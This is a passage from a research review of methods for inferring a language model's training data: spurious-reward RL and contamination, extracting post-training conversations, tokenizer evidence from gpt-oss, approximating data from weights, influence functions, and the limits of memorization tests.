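The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem. It then makes the tokens of better-rewarded answers more likely and those of worse-rewarded answers less likely. When a coin flip decides the rewards, these changes would cancel out on average without a safeguard called clipping. Once a token's probability is more than, say, 20% above or below its value at the start of an update, clipping blocks changes that would push it further away but still allows those that bring it back.

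Clipping favours tokens that are already likely. If a token's probability starts at 0.5, its limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and training pulls it back if it passes either one. If it starts at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches the upper limit and training never pulls it back down. Random rewards therefore tend to raise its probability.

Researchers disagree about which likely behaviour is strengthened by training with spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's habit of reasoning in Python code that it can't run. Before this training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. The training raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%.

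Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards mainly help Qwen recall answers it has memorized. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains. Shao and colleagues' results on competition problems are consistent with this explanation. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but rewards other than those for correct answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points on AIME 2025.

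However, the arithmetic test can't distinguish memorized answers from other patterns to which the model assigns high probability. In the ten-step calculations, Qwen's typical token probability was about 0.5, so clipping would not have helped whether or not the model had seen the problems.

Other studies suggest that contamination doesn't fully explain why spurious rewards help. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, where it almost never used code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) offers an explanation for gains on uncontaminated tests. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of Olmo 2 trained on identical answers and random rewards gained 4.5 and 0.6 points, so the effect depends on what a model has learned by that stage of pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, describes the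 cause as unresolved.

Whatever the cause, a large gain by Qwen on an old mathematics test is weak evidence that a training method teaches reasoning. Researchers should repeat the experiment on another family of models and on problems newer than the model, and include a control run with random rewards.

The same caution applies to interpretability. For example, Venhoff and colleagues steered Qwen base models to reason and measured the improvement on MATH-500, so steering might have helped the models recall solutions they had seen. Recall can't be the full explanation, because the small Qwen2.5-Math model improved much less than the larger Qwen models. Repeating the experiment on newer problems would show how much recall contributed.

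### Making a model write its post-training data

An instruct model learns from conversations in which special tokens mark the start of each turn. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the tokens that open a user's turn. A model prompted this way invents a user's message and usually answers it. Because these tokens first appear in post-training, the researchers expected the invented conversations to resemble the post-training data.

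Barbero and colleagues tried to extract training data from Olmo 2 13B, whose 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples are public. They generated a million conversations with Olmo and found the closest training example for each using an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. In one match, Olmo had written the same arithmetic question as the training example but with different multiple-choice options. The embedding similarity was 0.986, but the character similarity was only 0.699, well below the usual cutoff of 0.9 for memorization. They estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of what can be extracted.

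A close match in meaning is weaker evidence than a long identical passage, because many exercises resemble one another. The special tokens also raised the average similarity to the nearest example only from 0.857, with just the token that starts a document, to 0.892.

The generated data was still useful for training. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 2 7B on about 930,000 generated examples after filtering them. It scored 60.5% on MMLU, compared with 61.2% after training on the real data, and did better on school-level mathematics. But it scored 50.3% instead of 66.2% on a test of following instructions, probably because the generated set contained too few examples of that kind.

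Reinforcement learning can leave similar traces. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers trained from a Qwen2.5 base model on public problems, reproduced some of those problems word for word. This is surprising because the training rewards good answers and doesn't directly teach the model to write the questions. The probability of generating some questions rose from 10⁻¹¹ in the base model to 10⁻⁵ after training.

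Given the same prompt, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct also produced a plausible request for help with a Python error. Alibaba hasn't released the training examples, so outsiders can't check whether that request was among them. Researchers could still use such text to train a dictionary for the model, since web text often lacks the features that matter in chat.

### What gpt-oss's rare tokens revealed

A tokenizer also contains evidence about training data. Most developers build one with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it was common in the text used to build the tokenizer.

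OpenAI describes the training data for its *gpt-oss* models only as trillions of tokens of text "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* looked for more detail in the tokenizer and in the starting vector the model learned for each token. About 936 tokens had very short vectors, which suggests the model never saw them in training. Nearly all were reserved tokens or unusual bytes. Among tokens outside the basic Latin alphabet, many of those with the longest vectors were Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites.

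The tokenizer alone can't show that gpt-oss trained on those phrases, because OpenAI built its vocabulary for earlier models, perhaps from different text. The study therefore tested whether gpt-oss and GPT-5 could translate 50 of the Chinese tokens. The models recognized some of them, which they could hardly have done without seeing them in training. The models were more likely to recognize phrases that appeared more often on GitHub (rank correlation 0.448), but those phrases may also be more common on the web in general. The vector lengths are less reliable evidence. One reader pointed out that many factors affect them, and that the argument about unused tokens depends on training settings the study assumed.

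Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, compared tokenizers by their tokens with at least three Chinese characters. They classified 773 (46.6%) of these tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary as spam or otherwise out of place, compared with 48 (1.0%) in Qwen's and 17 (0.17%) in DeepSeek's. Llama 3 had only six, but they made up 5.8% of the total because it has few such tokens.

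They also tried to estimate how common a phrase was in the training data. Byte-pair encoding adds frequent combinations to the vocabulary first, so a token's number roughly indicates its frequency. After measuring this relationship on public datasets, they estimated that pages related to one adult-film actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. Nobody can check the figure without OpenAI's data, and it strictly applies to the text used to train the tokenizer rather than the model.

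Such tokens don't identify a source either. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) measured pollution of 0.50% to 83.38% across 11 public Chinese collections, so OpenAI's 46.6% could have come from ordinary web text with little filtering.

### Finding a substitute for the training data

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used the difference between two checkpoints to choose public text that would have much the same effect as the hidden data. If θ₀ is the model before fine-tuning, θ_f is the model after it, and g(x) is the direction in which training on document x would first move the weights, the method looks for a set of documents B with a high value of

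Σ g(x) · (θ_f − θ₀)

where the sum runs over the documents in B. Picking the documents with the highest individual scores gives many near-duplicates, so the software adds one at a time and takes into account those already chosen. For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model supplies the labels. To save compute, the method uses only the gradients of the last layer.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 medium to sort news articles into four subjects, then selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages without using any of the original articles. A model trained on these passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the real data. On a task with 14 categories, the selected passages gave only 60%, compared with 40% for random passages and 88% for the real data.

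They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on web documents. For the 3B version, training on the selected text gave a perplexity of 2.3 (lower is better), compared with 3.3 for random text and 2.0 for the real data. For the 1B version, choosing the text that was easiest to predict worked almost as well as the method (2.63 compared with 2.61). In both cases, the selected text was hardly more similar to the real data than random text was, so the method finds documents that have a similar training effect but doesn't recover the originals.

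The method also needs the weights from just before the training in question. Researchers have these for the post-training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, because Meta released the base model, but Meta never published the random weights from which the base model's pretraining began. Meta's post-training was also far larger and more complicated than the training in the experiments, which used 10,000 short examples in a single stage.

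### Influence functions without the training data

Influence functions are meant to support a stronger conclusion, that a particular document contributed to a particular behaviour. They require the training data to supply the documents to score and to estimate the curvature of the loss, H. Outsiders studying Llama or Qwen don't have that data, so they have to use another collection of text for both purposes.

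Replacing H can change which document comes first. Take two directions in weight space, and suppose the gradient for the behaviour is (1, 1), the gradient for document A is (2, 0) and the gradient for document B is (0, 1). To score a document, multiply its gradient by the behaviour's in each direction, divide by the curvature there and add the results. If the real data has a curvature of 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second, the scores are

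A: 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5

B: 1 ÷ 1 = 1

If the substitute text has the opposite curvatures, A scores 2 and B scores 0.25. This could happen if the real data included a lot of code, which depends on the first direction, and the substitute included very little. The calculation would then exaggerate the influence of code.

The ranking also depends on the choice of candidates, and some document will always come first, even if the model never trained on any of them. The ranking is useful for planning an experiment because it shows which of the available documents would probably strengthen the behaviour if used for training, but it can't show which documents Meta or Alibaba used.

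Morris and colleagues' method doesn't use H, but their results show how much the choice of candidates can matter. Accuracy on the news task was 81.8% when they selected training text from other news articles of the same kind, 79.2% with Wikipedia passages, and 36.3% with film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

### Frequency, order and absence

None of these methods can measure how often a document appeared in a model's training data. Cooper and colleagues found strong evidence that several models of similar size were trained on the whole Harry Potter book, yet the models memorized very different amounts of it. Repetition makes memorization more likely, but so do a larger model and other training choices, so two models can memorize a text to different degrees after seeing it equally often.

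Comparing a model's base and instruct versions can roughly separate what it saw in pretraining from what it saw in post-training, but the weights don't otherwise show when it saw something. Even text that a model writes after the special chat tokens may come from more than one stage of training. Barbero and colleagues found that Olmo 2 was more likely to memorize a post-training example if similar ones had appeared earlier in training.

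Showing that a model wasn't trained on a document is the hardest, because models memorize so little of their training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on *Sandman Slim*, a novel in Books3, but the test detected less than 0.4% of it. Results can also depend on prompt length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the share extracted from the same model rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. An auditor who finds no trace of a dangerous document in a model therefore can't conclude that the developer left it out. Without the training data, researchers can be sure a document was left out only if it was written after the model was released.
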